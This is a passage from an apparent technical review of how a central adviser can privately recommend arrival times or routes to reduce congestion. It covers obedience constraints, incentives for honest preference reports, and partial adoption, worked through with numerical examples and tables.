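These numerical solutions need some caution because the calculation checks only whether a user could gain by moving slightly from the suggested time. Heydaribeni and Savla argue that this is enough because a user's expected cost is always a bowl-shaped function of when they join. Their proof doesn't account for arrival rates that fall over time. If many people join between 8:00 and 9:00 and few between 9:00 and 10:00, the expected cost of joining can rise during the first hour and fall during the second, which isn't a bowl shape. Some users in the numerical solutions might therefore gain from a larger move. The theorems don't depend on this step, since any obedient rule must at least rule out gains from small moves.

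### A constructed example with two opening times

A smaller example can be checked against moves of every size. Suppose the centre opens at either 9:00 or noon, with equal probability, and *μ* and *c* are still 0.5. The adviser sends the following shares of the crowd:

| Suggested time | Share per hour if opening is at 9:00 (%) | Share per hour if opening is at noon (%) | Chance of a 9:00 opening, given the suggestion |
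|---|---|---|---|
| 7:20 to 9:20 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 9:20 to 11:00 | 30 | 15 | ⅔ |
| 11:00 to 14:00 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

A user told to join at a time before 9:20 knows that the centre opens at 9:00. Their cost is 0.83 if they join at any time from 7:20 to 9:20, and higher if they join earlier or later. A user told to join at a time after 11:00 knows that the centre opens at noon. Their cost is 1 if they join at any time from 11:00 to 14:00, and higher otherwise.

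Those told a time in between are unsure when the centre will open. For them, each hour's delay adds 0.1 to the cost if it opens at 9:00 and subtracts 0.2 if it opens at noon. Because a 9:00 opening is twice as likely, these effects cancel on average, and they have no reason to change their time within that period. Going before 9:20 would mean a long wait if the centre opens at noon, and going after 11:00 would mean being served late if it opens at 9:00. Everyone therefore has reason to follow the advice.

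| Policy | Cost, 9:00 opening | Cost, noon opening | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Announcement to everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private suggestions | 0.875 | 1.042 | 0.958 |
| Compulsory assignment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the adviser says nothing, people join between 7:00 and 11:00, as though they knew the centre would open at 9:00. On days when it opens at noon, they wait three hours longer. An announcement removes that extra wait. Private suggestions then cut the average wait from 60 minutes to 55. With these suggestions, joining times on 9:00 days span three hours and 40 minutes, compared with four hours after an announcement. On noon days they span four hours and 40 minutes, as the theorem requires.

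This rule achieves only about 8 per cent of the possible improvement over an announcement, though a better rule may exist. Private suggestions achieved more than 80 per cent in the good-day example with separate slots. The two examples aren't directly comparable, because full disclosure was no better than silence in the good-day example but provides most of the benefit in this one.

### When telling commuters more helps or harms

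Very little other theory deals with private advice about when to join a queue. Rivera and colleagues' lottery for four travellers does, but it covers only small groups who already know the conditions. In *Strategic arrivals to a queue with service rate uncertainty* (2019), Ravner and Sakuma study people who choose an arrival time without knowing how fast the queue will move. They compare different levels of knowledge rather than lotteries over suggested times.

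Studies of commuting with uncertain road capacity are more common. They mostly concern information that tells people about conditions and leaves the choice of time to them, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call descriptive information in *The value of partial and full pre-trip information under stochastic demand*. Prescriptive information instead recommends what to do. The results show how much an adviser could achieve by describing conditions, and when doing so might backfire.

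De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) questioned whether better information always reduces congestion. In their model, drivers choose a departure time and one of two routes, and the capacity of each route varies at random. Telling all drivers the exact capacities lowers the expected cost of travel. Imperfect information does not always lower it, because drivers can change their departure times in ways that make the queues worse.

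Han, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *The value of pre-trip information on departure time and route choice*, found that full and accurate information can raise costs when there are two routes and both capacity and the travel time on an empty road vary. Such information helps if only capacity varies. They also found that severe drops in capacity make full information more likely to help, even when it isn't completely accurate.

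Wu and colleagues consider a single road on which both the capacity and the number of commuters vary from day to day. They prove that telling everyone both facts never raises the average cost. Giving everyone accurate information about only one can raise it if capacity and the number of commuters are moderately correlated.

To illustrate their formulas, suppose 5,000 people commute on busy days and 2,000 on quiet days, and half of all days are busy. The road normally lets through 6,000 cars an hour, but on one day in five it lets through only 3,000. These reduced-capacity days consist of quiet days (14 per cent of all days) and busy days (6 per cent), perhaps because the authority schedules some roadworks for holidays. Commuters know these odds. Following Wu and colleagues, a minute in the queue counts as about 1.6 times as bad as a minute of arriving early, and a minute of arriving late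 as 3.9 times as bad. The table gives the daily average in equivalent minutes of arriving early.

| What commuters know before leaving | Cost (minutes of early arrival) |
|---|---|
| Only the odds | 41.1 |
| Today's capacity | 42.6 |
| Today's capacity and number of commuters | 32.5 |

When people hear that capacity is reduced, they spread their departures over a longer period, which makes the commute as burdensome as arriving 62 minutes early. This caution is usually unnecessary, because most of those days are quiet. On days with normal capacity the figure is about 38 minutes, which isn't low enough to make up for it. Also telling people the number of commuters removes the problem. An app that announces lane closures but not expected demand could therefore make the average commute slightly worse.

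This guarantee for full information assumes that the number of commuters doesn't depend on travel conditions. *Information and time-of-usage decisions in the bottleneck model* (Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey, 1999) lets the number depend on the cost of the trip. According to Wu and colleagues' review, the paper found that information could then reduce welfare. The review also describes a 2021 study by Yu and colleagues in which inaccurate information sometimes worked better than accurate information, provided that commuters acted on it.

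## Personalised times and truthful reporting of preferences

An adviser may be able to look up when someone's shift starts, but can only learn about a school run or a dislike of early mornings by asking. Users may then give whatever answer gets them a better time.

In the earlier example, 70 of 100 users prefer slot A, and each extra user adds 0.8 minutes to a slot's wait. Suppose the adviser asks users for their preferences, insists on a 50:50 split and draws lots to decide which 20 of the 70 must use B. Those 20 each lose 70 minutes, compared with 60 for those who get A, so an honest user who prefers A can expect to lose 62.9 minutes.

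Now suppose A is at 9 a.m. and one user falsely claims that they can't come at any other time. That user gets A for certain and saves 2.9 minutes on average. If all 70 users make the same claim, the adviser must either disbelieve them or send them all to A, where the wait rises to 76 minutes.

### Honest reports and obedient choices

Incentive compatibility means that users do best by reporting their real preferences to the adviser. The obedience constraint is separate and concerns what users do after they receive a recommendation. The exact draw ignores preferences, so it gives nobody a reason to misreport them, but it fails the obedience constraint.

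The reverse can also happen. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two people who each choose between the beach and the mountains. The first has no preference, and the adviser picks a place for them at random. The second gets 0.5 for going to the beach. If the second person is sociable, they also get 1 for being in the same place as the first; if they are solitary, they get 1 for being in the other place. The adviser tells a sociable person to go to the beach and a solitary person to go wherever the first person isn't.

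Everyone who reports their preferences honestly has reason to follow the adviser's suggestion. A sociable person who reports honestly and obeys expects a payoff of 1. But if they claim to be solitary, they can infer from the suggestion where the first person is going. They can then do the opposite, find company every time and expect a payoff of 1.25. Kearns and colleagues call this a double deviation, because the person lies and then disobeys.

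The adviser therefore has to make honesty and obedience worthwhile together. Let *s* be the slot suggested to user *i*, and *x* the slots suggested to everyone else. If *r* is the user's true report, the condition is

E[*c*ᵢ(*s*, *x*) | *r*] ≤ E[*c*ᵢ(*f*(*s*), *x*) | *r*′]

for every other report *r*′ and every rule *f* for turning a suggestion into a choice. Most of the results below are approximate: they allow a user to gain by breaking the rules, but only up to a stated amount.

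### How one report can change everyone's advice

In the 70:30 example, the 56:44 split that users will obey also removes most of the reason to lie, since falsely claiming that only 9 a.m. is possible now saves at most 0.4 minutes.

A simple way to personalise times is to collect everyone's preferences, compute a Nash equilibrium and tell people their part in it. But this method can reward lying, even in a huge crowd. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which many people who like company choose between the beach and the mountains. When everyone goes to the same place, those who prefer it get 10 and the rest get 5. Everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the mountains. Suppose the adviser always picks the place that the minority prefers, and mountain lovers outnumber beach lovers by one. Everyone is then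 sent to the beach. If one mountain lover claims to prefer the beach, mountain lovers appear to be the minority, so everyone is sent to the mountains and the liar gets 10 instead of 5.

In this example, one person's report determines where everybody goes, even though one person's trip makes almost no difference to anyone else. A Nash equilibrium does not rule out gaining from a lie that changes where the others go.

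### Hiding each report from the rest of the crowd

The remedy comes from differential privacy, a standard for computing with personal data so that no one person's data has much effect on the results. The ordinary version is too strict here, because a user's own suggestion has to depend on what that user wants. Kearns and colleagues therefore introduced joint differential privacy, which restricts only what the other users hear. For any set *B* of possible suggestions to the others,

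P(others' suggestions are in *B* | *r*) ≤ e^ε · P(others' suggestions are in *B* | *r*′) + δ,

where *r* and *r*′ are any two reports that the user might make. If ε is 0.01 and δ is negligible, a lie can raise the probability of any pattern by only about 1 per cent of what it was.

The argument that lying then gains little goes as follows:

1. The adviser computes a split that is close to a Nash equilibrium for the reported preferences. An honest user who knew where everyone else was going could save at most a small amount *η* by choosing another slot.
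2. If the user lies, the others hear almost the same suggestions as before. When no outcome costs more than *U*, this changes the user's expected cost, for any way of responding to the others, by at most about *U*(ε + δ).
3. Having lied, the user can obey or disobey, but can't do better than choosing the best slot given where the others are going.
4. An honest user was already within *η* of that best slot, so lying, disobeying or doing both gains at most *η* + *U*(ε + δ).

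If the computation fails with probability *β*, the limit rises by *Uβ*. For example, no user can gain more than about 2 minutes if the worst possible cost is 100 minutes, *η* is 1 minute, ε is 0.01 and the other terms are negligible.

The argument needs a Nash equilibrium because an honest user's slot must be nearly the best one given where the others actually go. In a correlated equilibrium, the suggested slot is best only given what the user can infer from the suggestion. A user can therefore gain by telling a lie that leads to a more revealing suggestion, as the sociable person did. The 2012 paper used correlated equilibria, so it had to assume that users could opt out of the adviser but not lie to it. That assumption is reasonable if an employer can confirm someone's shifts, but not if the adviser asks how much someone dislikes mornings.

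Rogers and Roth (2013), in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, removed the assumption for crowded roads and similar problems by computing a Nash equilibrium instead. They compare their adviser to a GPS device, which can't check what drivers enter or make them use it or follow its route. Their result also doesn't depend on a prior. Reporting preferences truthfully is close to a user's best policy whatever the others prefer, so users don't have to agree with the adviser about the odds, which the 70:10 rule required.

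An adviser who can also charge tolls faces the same difficulty. *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (2015) points out that the right tolls depend on what users want to do, so users may lie when asked.

### What the noise costs

Rogers and Roth's adviser simulates a crowd of self-interested users before sending any suggestions. It places everyone in a slot and keeps count of the people in each. It then goes through the users in turn, moving anyone whose reported preferences imply a large enough gain from switching. After enough rounds for the moves to stop, it tells each user their final slot.

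One user's report can affect another's suggestion only through the counters, so the adviser adds random noise to them to hide any one person's moves. Hiding a user who moved many times would take a lot of noise, but in a large crowd someone who has just moved has no reason to move again until many others have. The adviser can therefore cap each user's moves and limit the noise.

A smaller ε makes lying less useful but requires noisier counters, which leave the final split further from equilibrium and so make *η* larger. Leaving out logarithms, Rogers and Roth's *η* is proportional to (*m*/(*n*ε))^(1/3) for *m* slots and *n* users. The best compromise makes *η* and ε about the same size, which happens when both are proportional to (*m*/*n*)^(1/4). To halve the possible gain from lying, the adviser therefore needs 16 times as many users.

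These guarantees are too weak for a real city, even if the adviser has a million users. Suppose there are two slots, each extra user raises a slot's cost by 1/*n* of the highest possible cost, and the adviser moves people only when this would cut their cost by at least a tenth of that maximum. Suppose also that ε is 0.1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the counters are too inaccurate. By Rogers and Roth's formulas, the noise is then small enough for their proof only if there are several billion users. Those formulas cover the worst case, so a user who lies might gain far less in practice.

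*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2014) improved the rate at which the possible gain from lying shrinks as users are added. The gain falls with the cube root of the number of users, so eight times as many users halve it. The method covers any situation in which a user's payoff depends on their own choice and a few totals, such as the number of people in each slot. The adviser can also aim for whichever equilibrium does best on a chosen measure, as long as that measure is a sum over users' choices. The running time grows exponentially with the number of totals, which rules out dividing a day into 96 quarter-hours.

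In general, some gain from lying is unavoidable. In another of Kearns and colleagues' examples, from the 2015 paper, one person has a favourite of two places and slightly prefers to be alone there, while a second person wants to join them. The only exact equilibrium sends both to the first person's favourite. The first person can therefore claim to prefer the other place, so that the second person is sent there, and enjoy the real favourite alone.

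### CRAB: start with favourites and move whoever gains most

Ikegami and colleagues designed an adviser that adds no noise. They call it CRAB, short for Credible Recommender based on Agent-made Billboard. Each user reports how much they value each slot and how much they mind congestion. A user's payoff is

value of the slot − λ · *n*/*t*,

where *n* is the number of people in the slot, *t* is its capacity and λ is the user's aversion to congestion. CRAB puts everyone in their favourite slot. It then finds the user who would gain most by moving, moves them and repeats, choosing at random when users tie. It stops when nobody can gain more than a small preset amount. The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium for the reported preferences, and users hear only their final slot.

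In a constructed example with ten users, eight prefer 9:00 and two prefer 10:00. A slot with *n* people has a wait of 2*n* minutes, and going at the time a user finds less convenient feels like 5 extra minutes of waiting. The queue from 9:00 clears before 10:00.

| Stage | Users at 9:00 | Users at 10:00 | Cost of staying at 9:00 | Cost of moving to 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in their favourite slot | 8 | 2 | 16 | 11 |
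| After one move | 7 | 3 | 14 | 13 |
| After two moves | 6 | 4 | 12 | 15 |

The last two columns are for a user who prefers 9:00. After two moves, none of the six people still at 9:00 would gain by leaving. The two who moved each have a cost of 13 minutes, which would rise to 14 if they went back, so everyone has reason to obey. In this case the result also has the lowest possible social cost, an average of 11.4 minutes including inconvenience. Applied to the 70:30 crowd, the same procedure makes 14 moves and stops at the 56:44 split.

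Suppose one of the eight falsely claims that only 9:00 is possible. CRAB moves two of the other seven, and the liar stays at 9:00 with a cost of 12 minutes. An honest user has a one-in-four chance of being moved and an expected cost of 12.25 minutes, so the lie saves 15 seconds on average and never more than a minute. No other lie saves more, because whatever one person reports, the honest users settle so that six people are at 9:00 and four at 10:00.

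If all eight tell the lie, nobody moves and each has a cost of 16. Any one of them could cut their own cost to 11 by admitting they are flexible. With six liars or fewer, the split is still 6:4, but the two users who move are both honest ones. A later section discusses whether that is fair.

### The limit on what a lie can gain

Ikegami and colleagues prove that no user can gain more than λ/*t* by lying, disobeying or not joining, provided that everyone else joins, reports honestly and obeys. This bound is the congestion aversion divided by the capacity, which is how much worse one extra person makes a slot for each of its users. The bound is 2 minutes in the ten-person example, where the largest actual gain is 1 minute, and 0.8 minutes in the 70:30 example, where the largest actual gain is 0.4 minutes.

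The proof assumes two slots of equal capacity and users who mind congestion equally and differ only in which slot they prefer. A second theorem allows the slots' capacities to differ and users to have either high or low congestion aversion. The limit on a user's gain is then the higher aversion divided by the smaller capacity. There is no proof for three or more slots, but in the simulations no user gained more than the corresponding limit.

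Ikegami and colleagues point out that the limit on what someone can gain by lying tends to zero if capacity keeps growing with the crowd. A clinic's capacity doesn't grow because more patients use an app, so the limit stays the same, but it is still small compared with the wait. In a slot with 50 people, the cost of waiting is 50λ/*t*, so lying can save a patient at most 2 per cent of that.

CRAB can do without noise because it solves problems in which every slot gets worse as it fills. In the beach example people liked company, so there were two very different equilibria, and one user's report could determine which was reached. When crowding makes slots worse, the crowd's overall preferences nearly fix the equilibrium loads. A single lie may change which people go where, but how a user fares depends only on how many people are in their slot. This reasoning makes it plausible that the limit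 holds for many separate slots, but less plausible for long charging sessions, which overlap, and for queues that carry over.

### How good the resulting split is

To measure how far CRAB falls short of compulsory assignment, Ikegami and colleagues divide the total payoff under CRAB by the highest total that any assignment could achieve. They consider large crowds that outgrow the available capacity, so that even the best total is negative. A ratio of 1 is therefore ideal, and a higher ratio means a larger loss. If a share *s* of users, at least half, prefers the same slot, the ratio is at most

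¼(2*s* − 1)⁴ + ½(2*s* − 1)³ + (13/4)(2*s* − 1)² + 1.

| Share preferring the same slot (%) | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 1.13 |
| 70 | 1.56 |
| 80 | 2.31 |
| 90 | 3.44 |
| 100 | 5.00 |

CRAB is therefore close to ideal when tastes are evenly divided, but its guarantee is weak when nearly everyone wants the same time, which is when a city most needs help. Both results are for worst cases, and the actual loss can be smaller. In the 70:30 example, waiting and inconvenience together average 61.98 minutes under CRAB, compared with a lowest possible average of 61.84, reached with 53 users in A. Counting only waiting and inconvenience, the loss is about 0.2 per cent.

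The starting point and the order of moves also affect the total payoff. Ikegami and colleagues compared six versions of the procedure in 2,160 simulated settings with two slots. The version that started everyone in their favourite slot and moved whoever would gain most had the highest total payoff, or tied for it, in 90 per cent of the settings.

### Running times

Ikegami and colleagues also timed CRAB against the privacy-based method from Kearns and colleagues' 2015 paper:

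| Users | Slots | CRAB (seconds) | Privacy-based method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.003 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.005 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.013 | 29.3 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.022 | 72.0 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.0647 | 466 |

With 500 users and five slots, CRAB was about 7,200 times as fast as the privacy-based method, which took eight minutes. An adviser who prepares tomorrow's times overnight could easily wait that long, but the gap widens with more users. The privacy-based method's running time grew 16-fold from 200 users to 500. At that rate, it would take more than five days for 5,000 users, while CRAB would need about four seconds.

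The running times come from CRAB's own designers, and a faster implementation of the rival method might narrow the gap. But part of the gap is inherent, because Rogers and Roth's version of the private method runs for a fixed number of steps, which grows with the square of the number of users, whereas CRAB stops as soon as no user wants to move.

With the noisy methods, users also learn almost nothing about another person's preferences from the suggestions they receive, even if they share those suggestions with each other. CRAB is faster but doesn't guarantee this privacy. It does have a guarantee for people who haven't yet joined, which is relevant when only some people use the system.

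### Asking users for less

All these methods assume that people can state their preferences in full, which Ikegami and colleagues doubt. Ranking every available time is tedious, and few people could say how they would weigh a 10-minute wait in one slot against 25 minutes in another and 30 in a third. The researchers suggest estimating preferences from how people use the app over time.

Yang, Pan and Zhu (2025), in *Preference-Centric Route Recommendation*, describe an adviser that offers every driver two routes each day, records which one the driver takes and adjusts the next day's offers. It scores a route by the average probability that the driver would choose it over each alternative. It sometimes offers low-scoring routes too, because it would otherwise learn nothing new about them.

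Yang and colleagues prove that the average shortfall of their offers, compared with always offering the driver's best-scoring route, tends to zero over time. The limit they prove falls slowly. For a driver with five routes, it is still 0.84 after a year of daily use, which is above the largest shortfall possible on their scale, 0.8. In simulations on a small road network with up to 1,000 drivers, the shortfall declined at roughly the predicted rate. The simulated preferences depended only on travel times, so the simulations don't show how well the method would learn real people's preferences.

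An adviser could use the same approach to offer people a choice of two time slots, but Yang and colleagues assume that choices reflect preferences and do not prove any results about truthfulness. To mislead the adviser, a user would have to travel at the less convenient time, which is more of a burden than ticking a false box on a form. Doing so for a few days might still be worthwhile if it led to better offers for months afterwards.

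Apps also need honest information about conditions. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2025) studies navigation apps that learn about roads from drivers' reports. Drivers who always take the route that currently looks shortest may never find out that another has improved. A service that recommends time slots would have the same problem if nobody was willing to try a slot with a bad reputation.

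## Partial adoption and competing advisers

So far, we have assumed that everyone receives the advice. A real app reaches only some of the people who use a slot. The rest respond to the crowding that remains after others follow the advice, so they can undo part of the spreading.

Suppose the peak slot has a cost of *x* when a share *x* of users choose it, and the off-peak slot always has a cost of 0.6. Without advice, 60 per cent of users choose the peak, although total cost would be lowest with 30 per cent there. If 40 per cent of users always follow an app that sends them off-peak, the other 60 per cent all choose the peak, where the cost is still 0.6, so nothing changes. If 70 per cent did so, total cost would be at its lowest, but each of them would face a cost of 0.6 while non-adopters faced 0.3.

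Non-adopters can also offset the crowding that bad advice causes. In the first two-slot example, 20 of 100 users followed a tip to slot A and the other 80 divided evenly, which left A with 60 people. If those 80 learn that A is busier, 30 of them will settle in A and 50 in B, making the split even again.

### Obedience for adopters, equilibrium for the rest

Zhu and Savla (2020), in *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, model people who adopt an adviser's recommendations alongside people who don't. Their model is of parallel roads, but it also fits separate time slots. Adopters are a fixed share of a large crowd. The adviser learns the state and privately recommends an option to each adopter. Non-adopters know only the prior, the adviser's rule and the share of adopters.

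Let *a*ₛ(*θ*) be the share of the whole crowd that hears "*s*" in state *θ*, and let *y*ₛ be the share made up of non-adopters who choose *s*. The *y*ₛ can't depend on the state, because non-adopters don't know it. Let *c*ₛ(*θ*) be the cost of slot *s* at its full load, *a*ₛ(*θ*) + *y*ₛ. The rule then has to meet two conditions, with both sums running over the states:

- for adopters, Σ *P*(*θ*) · *a*ₛ(*θ*) · [*c*ₛ(*θ*) − *c*ₜ(*θ*)] ≤ 0 for all slots *s* and *t*;
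- for non-adopters, Σ *P*(*θ*) · [*c*ₛ(*θ*) − *c*ₜ(*θ*)] ≤ 0 for every slot *s* that they use and every alternative *t*.

The first condition is the usual obedience constraint, which weights each state by how often it produces the suggestion. The second is a Wardrop equilibrium on average costs. The adviser must satisfy both at once because each group's load affects the other's costs.

Few non-adopters will have studied the rule of an app they don't use. Zhu and Savla say their method also works if non-adopters know nothing about it and treat every possible split of the adopters as equally likely. Over time, though, people can learn which slot is better on average just by using both.

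### The good-day example with non-adopters

In the good-day example, the off-peak slot always costs 1, while the peak slot costs *x* on good days and 1 + *x* on bad days. Good and bad days are equally likely. When everyone adopted the private 70:10 rule, it lowered the social cost from 1 to 0.90.

If only half the crowd adopts, the best rule sends all the adopters to the peak on good days and none on bad days. Half of the non-adopters, a quarter of the whole crowd, go to the peak every day. The peak then holds 75 per cent of the crowd on good days and 25 per cent on bad days, at costs of 0.75 and 1.25. These average 1, the same as off-peak, so no non-adopter gains by switching. Adopters face a cost of 0.75 on good days and 1 on bad days, an average of 0.875, which brings the social cost to 0.9375.

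At this level of adoption, the adviser tells its members the truth. It does not need to send members to the peak on bad days as a deterrent, because non-adopters already crowd the peak.

The next table gives the lowest social cost at other levels of adoption. In this example, telling adopters the whole truth is also the best public signal at every level.

| Adopters (%) | Social cost, best public signal | Social cost, best private rule | Adopters' cost, private rule | Non-adopters' cost, private rule |
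|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 25 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.813 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 75 | 0.953 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| 90 | 0.978 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.896 | 0.896 | – |

The public signal works best when half the crowd hears it. If fewer people hear it, too few respond, and if more do, too many head for the peak on good days. When everyone hears it, the social cost is the same as when no one does.

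### Why growth can't hurt a well-run private rule

Zhu and Savla prove that, under private advice, the lowest social cost in the table never rises as adoption grows. The result holds for any number of separate slots and any cost shape, as long as no slot gets better as it fills. It covers rules that use one fixed split of adopters in each state. With two slots and straight-line costs, no other private rule does better than these.

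In the proof, the adviser tells new members to do what they were already doing. Suppose adoption in the good-day example rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The newcomers are a quarter of the crowd, and half of them used to go to the peak. Each day, whatever the state, the adviser tells a random half of the newcomers "peak" and the rest "off-peak". The loads are still 75 and 25 per cent, so the social cost is still 0.9375.

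Everyone still has reason to follow the advice. A user told "peak" may be getting either the old, informed suggestion or the new, uninformed one. Peak was at least as good as off-peak for people in either position, so it is at least as good on average. The adviser can therefore always match the old result and may find a better one, such as the 0.908 in the table.

An adviser with only a public signal can't do this, because newcomers must receive the same signal as everyone else. The guarantee for private signals also depends on the adviser knowing how many people have joined and adjusting its rule. Zhu and Savla contrast this with earlier studies in which the rule stays fixed and adopters' costs can rise as more people join.

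In one of Zhu and Savla's numerical examples, informing every driver is worse than informing nobody. Five units of traffic choose between two roads. In the first state, which has probability 0.6, the roads cost 5 + 4*f* and 25 + 2*f*, where *f* is the traffic on that road. In the second, they cost 20 + *f* and 15 + 2*f*. The average costs per driver below follow from these formulas and the traffic splits that Zhu and Savla report.

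| Adopters (%) | Adopters know the state | Best public signal | Best private rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.67 | 22.67 | 22.67 |
| 25 | 22.57 | 22.57 | 22.27 |
| 50 | 23.04 | 22.67 | 21.93 |
| 75 | 23.67 | 22.67 | 21.93 |
| 100 | 23.67 | 22.67 | 21.93 |

The best public signal is truthful when a quarter of drivers follow the advice, but reveals nothing at the three higher adoption levels. The best private rule reaches its full effect by 50 per cent adoption, and the traffic on each road stays the same beyond that. Compulsory assignment would lower the average to 21.5. The whole range is narrow, so even the best advice saves only about 3 per cent.

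Zhu and Savla found a similar pattern when delays rose with the fourth power of traffic, and on a small network whose routes share roads. In the shared-road examples, though, a truthful public signal worked best at every level of adoption.

### Free-riding on people who spread out

The theorem does not cover whether people will want to join. Suppose 90 per cent of the crowd adopts and the adviser wants to keep the peak load at 70 per cent of the crowd on good days and 10 per cent on bad days. The non-adopters, who are 10 per cent of the crowd, all go to the peak every day, so the adviser sends another 60 per cent there on good days and nobody on bad days.

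Non-adopters pay 0.7 on good days and 1.1 on bad days, an average of 0.90. On good days, two-thirds of adopters pay 0.7 and the rest pay 1, and on bad days they all pay 1, so their average is also 0.90. Non-adopters get the full benefit of the scheme without sharing any data or ever having to change slots, so nobody has a reason to join.

The 70:10 rule leaves adopters who hear "off-peak" exactly indifferent between the two slots. An adopter who ignored every suggestion and always went to the peak, as non-adopters do, would therefore do as well as one who obeyed. The rules with the lowest social cost have the same property once adoption passes about 65 per cent.

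The adviser can restore users' incentive to remain members by accepting a slightly higher social cost. If everyone were a member, it could send 68 per cent of them to the peak on good days and 18 per cent on bad days. Members' average cost would then be 0.907, compared with 0.93 for someone who left and always went to the peak. Membership would therefore be worthwhile as long as the nuisance of using the app added less than 0.023 to a member's cost. The adviser needs that margin in the obedience constraint anyway if users' beliefs differ from its own.

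An adviser that simply tells its members the truth gives people a reason to join at every level of adoption below 100 per cent, but the benefit of joining shrinks as membership grows. Suppose belonging to the app is a nuisance equivalent to a loss of 0.05. People keep joining until 80 per cent are members. Members then lose 0.95 plus the 0.05 nuisance, and non-adopters lose 1, so everyone is as well off as they would be without the adviser.

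### CRAB's guarantee for newcomers

Ikegami and colleagues state that an outsider never loses by joining CRAB, the adviser that starts people in their favourite slots and moves whoever gains most. This result, which they call safe participation, holds even if many others stay outside, provided that all members report honestly and follow its advice. Like the limit on lying, the theorem covers only two slots. It also assumes that every outsider goes to their favourite slot, perhaps out of optimism or because they know little about other people's plans.

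The guarantee works because CRAB balances the slots among its members without counting anyone else. In the earlier ten-person example, eight people prefer 9:00 and two prefer 10:00. A slot with *n* people has a wait of 2*n* minutes, and the less convenient time feels like 5 extra minutes. Suppose one person who prefers 9:00 stays outside. CRAB moves one member to 10:00, leaving six at 9:00 and three at 10:00. The outsider is then the seventh person at 9:00 and waits 14 minutes. If they joined, the split would be six at 9:00 and four at 10:00, and their expected wait plus inconvenience would be 12.25 minutes.

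If CRAB accounted for the outsider, it would move two members, and the outsider would wait only 12 minutes. Joining would then raise the outsider's expected cost by 15 seconds. Ignoring outsiders therefore gives them a reason to join, but while this one stays out, it raises the average cost for all ten people from 11.4 minutes to 12.1. It also gives members less reason to follow their recommendations, since a member assigned to 9:00 could save a minute by going at 10:00.

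The assumption about favourites matters. Suppose two outsiders prefer 9:00 but learn from experience that 10:00 is quieter. One settles at 10:00 and the other at 9:00, where the wait is 12 minutes. Joining would raise the 9:00 person's expected cost to 12.14, because CRAB might move them.

The guarantee also seems to depend on what outsiders prefer. Suppose instead that four of the ten people prefer 9:00 and six prefer 10:00, and that none of the six uses CRAB. Three of the four are members, and CRAB leaves them at 9:00. The fourth, an outsider, also goes at 9:00 and waits 8 minutes. If that person becomes a member, CRAB counts four members at 9:00 and none at 10:00, so it moves one of the four at random. Whoever moves joins the six outsiders at 10:00 and loses 19 minutes. The new member now loses 9.25 minutes on average, up from 8. Such an increase is less likely when members and outsiders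 have similar preferences.

Ikegami and colleagues also simulated people joining an adviser in markets with up to ten slots, and no outsider was worse off as a result at any market size or participation rate. The share of outsiders who gained rose with both market size and participation. These results are encouraging for a new app, but one with unusual members, such as early-shift workers, should check how heavily other people use each slot. An earlier routing adviser, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, has information about what outsiders do, but Ikegami and colleagues doubt that an adviser in a large market would have it.

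### Several advisers, each spreading its own users

When the slots are identical, separate advisers can spread users evenly without coordinating. If three apps serve 50, 30 and 20 of the 100 users, and each sends half its users to slot A and half to slot B, each slot gets 50 users.

Small apps have more trouble because of rounding. If 20 apps have five members each, no app can split its members evenly, so each sends three to one slot and two to the other. If each app picks the fuller slot at random, the number of users in A has a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the average wait rises by only 5 seconds. But if every app lists A first and gives it the extra person, A gets 60 users and the average wait rises by 1.6 minutes. In the extreme case, each of the 100 users has a personal assistant with a single client. If all the assistants break ties in favour of A, everybody goes to A and waits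 100 minutes.

Unequal demand causes a larger problem. Suppose ten apps have ten members each, and in every app seven members prefer A and three prefer B. As in the earlier 70:30 example, a slot with *n* people has a wait of 20 + 0.8*n* minutes, and using the less convenient slot feels like waiting 10 extra minutes. An app that counts only its own members predicts a wait of 25.6 minutes in A, which is too short to justify moving anyone. All ten apps make the same prediction, so A gets 70 people, who wait 76 minutes each. A single adviser for all 100 people would have moved 14 of the 70 to B.

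Publishing the total loads doesn't automatically solve this. If all ten apps see that yesterday's split was 70:30 and each tries to correct it alone, each moves all seven of its members who prefer A. The next day everyone is in B, and the wait is 100 minutes. The apps would get it right if each corrected only its own share of the imbalance, by moving a fifth of its members who prefer A. They need a common rule, but they don't have to share any personal data.

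Many navigation apps look for the best route for each driver rather than for drivers as a whole. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) describes a simulation of a motorway and the smaller roads beside it. With no app users, most traffic stays on the motorway, even though the smaller roads are faster. As the share of app users grows, the travel times converge. The paper points out that such apps push traffic towards a Nash equilibrium that may be inefficient for society. The social cost can therefore remain well above its minimum even when competing apps of this kind give matching advice.

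### Rival advisers who know the state

Little theory deals with rival advisers who choose what to reveal. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2018) comes closest. In its model, each group of travellers subscribes to a different traffic information system and gets a private signal from it. The paper compares how much the signals are worth to subscribers and works out how many people would choose each system. The systems don't compete by changing their rules, and the paper leaves the design of an ideal signal to later work.

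In the good-day example, competition might undo the benefit of the 70:10 rule. Suppose a large app uses the rule, giving its members an average cost of 0.90. A tiny rival then starts telling its own members whether each day is good or bad. They go to the peak on good days at a cost of 0.7 and off-peak on bad days at a cost of 1, for an average of 0.85. Users of the large app now have a reason to switch, but if they all did, everyone would know the state and the average cost would rise to 1.

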